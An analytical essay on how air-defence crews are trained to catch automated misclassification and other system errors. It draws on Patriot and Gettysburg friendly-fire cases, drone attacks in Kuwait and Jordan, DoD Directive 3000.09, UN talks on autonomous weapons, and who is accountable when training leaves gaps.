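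New command systems will change which errors crews need to practise. The Army's Integrated Battle Command System lets units use data from several radars. In a flight test in November 2015, a Patriot interceptor used data from a distant Sentinel radar to destroy a low-flying cruise missile, according to DOT&E. With a second radar, a crew might notice that a false track appears on only one. But if the system failed to match the two radars' data, it could show one aircraft as two. DOT&E's account of the flight tests covers whether the interceptors hit their targets, but not how the crews trained.

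The Army also wants to build more of its training into operational equipment. At a conference in London in April 2026, Amit Kapadia, a chief engineer in the Army's simulation and training organisation, said commanders no longer wanted separate boxes for training. Magnuson (2026) reports in *Army Moving Toward ‘Embedded Training’ to Blend Live, Simulated Exercises* that the plans include links to command systems and sensors. Kapadia gave a new helicopter as an example and did not mention air defence. He said his organisation was still working out how to build the training in.

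Patriot has had embedded training from the beginning, so the main question for its crews is whether links to the sensors would let simulated signals enter early enough for the real software to produce its own errors. Kapadia wants training systems to adapt quickly as warfare changes, which could help crews train on newly discovered faults sooner, provided the people who find the faults tell the scenario writers.

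### Drones that are hard to identify or detect

Drones make identification harder because both sides fly them, and a friendly drone returning to base can look much like an enemy one approaching along the same route. Drones can also be hard to detect, and the crew has no track to identify if one goes undetected.

In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. Officials first told reporters that the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone due back at about the same time. Later press accounts suggested that it had probably flown too low for them to detect. These early explanations would call for different training, so the attack should not serve as a standard example of mistaken identity unless the evidence supports the first one.

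The Army's findings are clearer on a more recent attack, in which an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran. Radar and other defensive measures did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which draws on an Associated Press account of the Army's report.

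The Army concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) reports earlier allegations that the deaths were preventable. A survivor has asked Congress for an independent investigation. The Army's report is nearly 400 pages but heavily redacted, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* (2026).

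Practice at judging ambiguous tracks would not have helped anyone at Port Shuaiba whose screen showed no track. A scenario based on that attack would need a drone that never appears on the radar, with any warning coming from a lookout or another unit. A scenario about mistaken identity would show two similar drones, one of them friendly. Judging by the Berlin spacecraft experiments, practice with one scenario would not help much with the other, so counter-drone crews probably need both.

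Crews would still need this training if detection improved. A radar adjusted to pick up small, slow objects is also likely to pick up more birds, which would give crews more false tracks to reject. A scenario that showed only drones would not prepare them for that.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning after the attack on Port Shuaiba, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

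The statement did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), sources familiar with the initial incident reports told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles.

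An undated Air Data News article notes that neither Central Command nor Kuwait's defence ministry had publicly confirmed which aircraft or weapon was involved. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service counted all three aircraft as losses to friendly fire, but that classification does not explain why anyone fired.

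One of the Journal's sources said that Kuwaiti forces were on edge after the drone strike when their radar detected the American jets. This would fit the earlier evidence on expectation, but the account comes from one anonymous person and does not mention training. If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, the pilot would have had different information and training from a ground crew. Without findings about what the pilot saw and had practised, the shootdown is not evidence that better training scenarios would have prevented it.

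### A figure the Army could publish

Some secrecy about training is reasonable. DOT&E put the details of the PDB-7 findings in a classified report, and an enemy who knew exactly how Patriot mislabels tracks might be able to imitate a friendly aircraft. But the Army could publish how many mislabelled friendly aircraft a typical crew faces in a year of training without revealing how often the real software makes that error, because scenario writers have to include rare errors more often than they really occur.

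It would also help to know how often holding fire is the right response to a questionable track. It was not the right response to any of the three questionable tracks in the 2012 exercise for fire control officers.

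## What do rules on autonomous weapons require of training, and who answers for gaps in it?

American policy requires the armed services to teach operators what an autonomous weapon can and cannot do, but it does not require that operators practise with the errors that testers have found. The main text, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot is therefore an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon in automatic mode but semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode, where an operator approves each target.

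### What the directive asks of training

Two clauses deal directly with training. One requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in "system capabilities, doctrine, and TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures) so that they can use appropriate judgement and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The other requires the services to set up and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand a system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" under realistic conditions. Only the second clause mentions limitations, and it does not require anyone to certify that a particular operator understands them.

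A strict reader could argue that operators must practise with wrong labels to understand the limits of Patriot's classification under realistic conditions. But a service could claim to comply after giving a lecture. Practice could prepare crews much better than a lecture, since in the Berlin spacecraft experiments, practice with missed alarms prepared students for the next one far better than a warning did.

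The clauses on testing are more demanding. Systems must undergo realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and testers must analyse unexpected behaviour. The directive's definition of failure includes human error, poor communications and unanticipated situations, so it would cover most of what went wrong in the shootdowns. But no clause requires testers to tell scenario writers about the errors they find. The armed services must monitor a system once it is in use, but only to learn when it needs more testing. The Army could meet all these requirements and still repeat the problem Hawley described from before 2003, when Patriot's known misclassifications never reached operator training.

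The strongest training requirements probably do not apply to Patriot. Before the Pentagon fields most new autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the service has demonstrated that its training lets operators exercise appropriate judgement. They must also verify that operators and commanders use that training to learn the system's limitations. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review, along with operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by aircraft, missiles and other objects. A Patriot battery defending an airfield and a cruiser with Aegis both appear to qualify for the exemption. The general training duties still apply to them, but the directive does not require a senior official to check the result.

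The directive has not guaranteed adequate training. An earlier version took effect in November 2012, but DOT&E rated Patriot training inadequate in its reports for each fiscal year from 2013 to 2017.

The central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no formal or agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. Vagueness is reasonable in a policy that covers everything from torpedoes to drones, but it gives an inspector little to measure. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, wrote that air defence had worked for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined either. In his experience, officials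 considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He argued that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The directive's wording may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for a review every year. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, a commentary from the week the deadline expired in early September, treated the update as still to come. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary in a June letter how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He worried that a hurried revision would shorten testing or limit operators' judgement, but none of his six questions was about training.

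### What other governments have agreed

The United States also launched the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding but has been endorsed by dozens of governments. It calls for states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limitations and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration is more specific than the directive about what training should achieve, since the directive does not mention automation bias. However, it does not specify how to train people, and a state could meet it without ever showing a crew a wrong label.

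The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In 2023, the group listed appropriate training and instructions for operators among the measures for states to take when necessary. Its latest report contains "elements for an instrument", which could become the basis for new rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The group agreed on the elements by consensus but did not decide whether they should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Both accounts focus on which weapons to prohibit and do not discuss operator training, so they don't show whether the elements cover practice with known failures.

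The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Safak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the conference could act only by consensus, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

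Existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons, but a dedicated treaty rule on training crews is unlikely before late 2028, if one comes at all. Such a rule may not be written with air defence in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Most systems that target aircraft and missiles would be restricted, and training could be one of the conditions for using them.

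### Is it fair to blame a crew for an error it never learned to recognise?

A draft US defence bill for fiscal 2027 would go further than the directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee wants systems designed and used so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This raises the question of what operators need before it is fair to hold them responsible.

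To reject a wrong label, an operator has to know that the system makes this kind of mistake, recognise the signs and have time to act. Crews rarely see a missile label outside training, so they depend on training for the first two. If the system labelled everything correctly in their training scenarios, they had little chance to learn either. It then seems unfair to blame them for accepting the label, particularly if their own organisation knew about the error. Even if the crew is not to blame, a commander might still have good reason to take it off duty until it has more training.

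The Tornado case fits this argument best. US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, as American Forces Press Service reported. But the investigators judged the crew against existing procedures and rules of engagement. A crew can follow bad procedures correctly, so clearing it doesn't show that the procedures or the training were sound.

In his 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley traced the operators' shortcomings to decisions that concept developers, software engineers, procedure writers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He wanted to find remedies rather than assign blame, so he did not identify anyone who had failed in a duty. This is a weakness if the aim is accountability, because spreading responsibility across five groups over two decades can easily leave nobody answerable.

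Hawley also left open whether users learned about the classification errors. He wrote that they did not or, if they did, that they took little effective action. The developers and testers have more to answer for if users did not learn about the errors, and the air defence branch's own commanders and trainers have more to answer for if they did.

Some people in the Army had been warned about Patriot's automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley recalls that the original guidance told units not to use it, and that in 1992 he warned system and training developers about relying on it. He also wrote a paper on the subject, which was unpublished at the time. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior warrant officer from the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley has an obvious interest in telling this story, but if it is right, the risk was foreseeable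 long before the shootdowns.

### Commanders should know their systems' limits

Critics of the argument can reply that officers accept a duty to understand their weapons and cannot just wait to be taught. The directive partly supports this, since it expects both commanders and operators to understand a system's limitations. But the duty is fair only if officers could have obtained the information.

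Several members of the USS Gettysburg's crew knew that IFF was unreliable. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found it wrong given the "totality of information" available to the crew, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They also cited a lack of training with the rest of the strike group.

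The two findings are compatible. A captain can ask his own crew what is broken and is responsible for making sure they tell the next watch, whereas a Patriot lieutenant in 2003 had no comparable way to learn the results of operational tests. But the captain of one ship does not decide how long a strike group practises together. A senior Navy official told reporters that fleet commanders certify ships for deployment only when they are manned, trained and equipped for the mission. If commanders are responsible for what their crews know, the officers who certified this group should also answer for how little its ships had practised together.

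Rules that give the decision to fire to someone higher in the chain of command also change who needs training. Hawley writes that after the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence, and that it still controlled every Patriot shot in 2017. An officer who approves a shot from a control centre needs to know about mislabelled jets as much as the crew does.

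### Other evidence may have been available

An operator who has never seen a particular error may still have enough evidence to notice it. An Army board reasoned this way about the F/A-18 shootdown when it recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director at the battalion's command centre. The board believed he had enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. According to the pilot's father, the interceptors reached the jet in under ten seconds, which is very little time to discover a mistake that several units had already made.

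In Hawley's account, the director's mistake seems to have been more about the system's mode than about failing to question the label. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had decided to keep Patriot in automatic mode but leave the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. The director said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them prepared, but because the system was in automatic mode, the order caused a launch. He either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure.

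This was how the system was supposed to work, so it is more reasonable to expect the director to have known about it than about a hidden software error. But the arrangement was at most about ten days old, and crews may have had no chance to practise with it. Whether he had ever rehearsed the order with launchers on standby would be highly relevant to the reprimand.

Hawley also describes the track differently from Central Command's summary, in which the batteries mistook the jet itself for a missile. He writes that radar interference created a false missile track and that the interceptor, finding no missile there, homed in on the nearby F/A-18. His own 2007 report had described the jet as misclassified. If his later account is correct, practice with ghost tracks would have been more relevant to this shootdown than the official summary suggests, because the director would have needed to recognise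 that the track was false.

### No training programme can show every failure

Armed forces can also reply that they cannot prepare crews for everything. The Navy official who discussed the Gettysburg findings admitted being unable to say "with full confidence" that the service had addressed everything that could happen. If nobody had discovered the error, this is a good defence of the trainers and also of the crew, who could not have practised for it.

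The reply is much weaker for known errors, such as the misclassifications in Patriot's tests. It is reasonable to expect trainers to have crews practise with the general problem of a jet labelled as a missile, even though they can't be expected to write a scenario for every possible combination of speed, height and transponder fault. Trainers could still fairly argue that they had limited time and more urgent threats to prepare for, provided they left the practice out knowingly and told commanders so.

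### What records would an investigator need?

To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need to know when each person learned about the error. A list of known faults would help if it gave the software version, how each fault looks on the screen, when testers found it and which scenarios include it. A log of the scenarios each operator has met would also help. It should record any wrong labels, whether the right action was to fire or hold fire, what the operator did and how often they had already run the scenario. The log should follow individuals because crews change.

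Suppose a crew shoots down a descending jet that its system has labelled an anti-radiation missile. The two records together might point to different people:

| What the records show | Who has most to explain |
|---|---|
| Testers found the error but did not tell the trainers | Developers and testers |
| Trainers knew about it but wrote no scenario | The training school |
| A scenario existed but the crew never ran it | The unit's commander |
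| The crew had recently caught the error in several unfamiliar scenarios | Possibly the crew, depending on the time and information it had |

Certificates cannot replace such a log. In the exercise Boese described in 2013, fire control officers received the same certificate whichever tracks they had faced. The Vincennes inquiry's list of exercises is closer to what an investigator would need, but it is not detailed enough.

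A log could also make blame less fair if investigators misused it. An operator who saw one mislabelled jet in a scenario two years earlier might not recognise another under fire, but a service might treat the log as proof that they could. Units might also run a scenario just to have it on record. Recording dates and results would help prevent such misuse, as would keeping training logs separate from disciplinary ones, although that separation would be hard to maintain after a fatal shootdown.

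It is not publicly known whether any force keeps both records and links them. The published findings on the Patriot, Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns do not mention such a system, but a force that had one would probably classify it, because a list of a weapon's faults would help an enemy. The US Army has at least made the connection after an accident. Hawley reports that it added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training and began teaching operators how to check the system's labels. The Navy now has an Office of Warfighting Advantage, whose job includes adding lessons from mishaps to future training. A list of known faults would let trainers start before an accident, using errors found in tests and near misses such as the one in Kuwait in February 2003.
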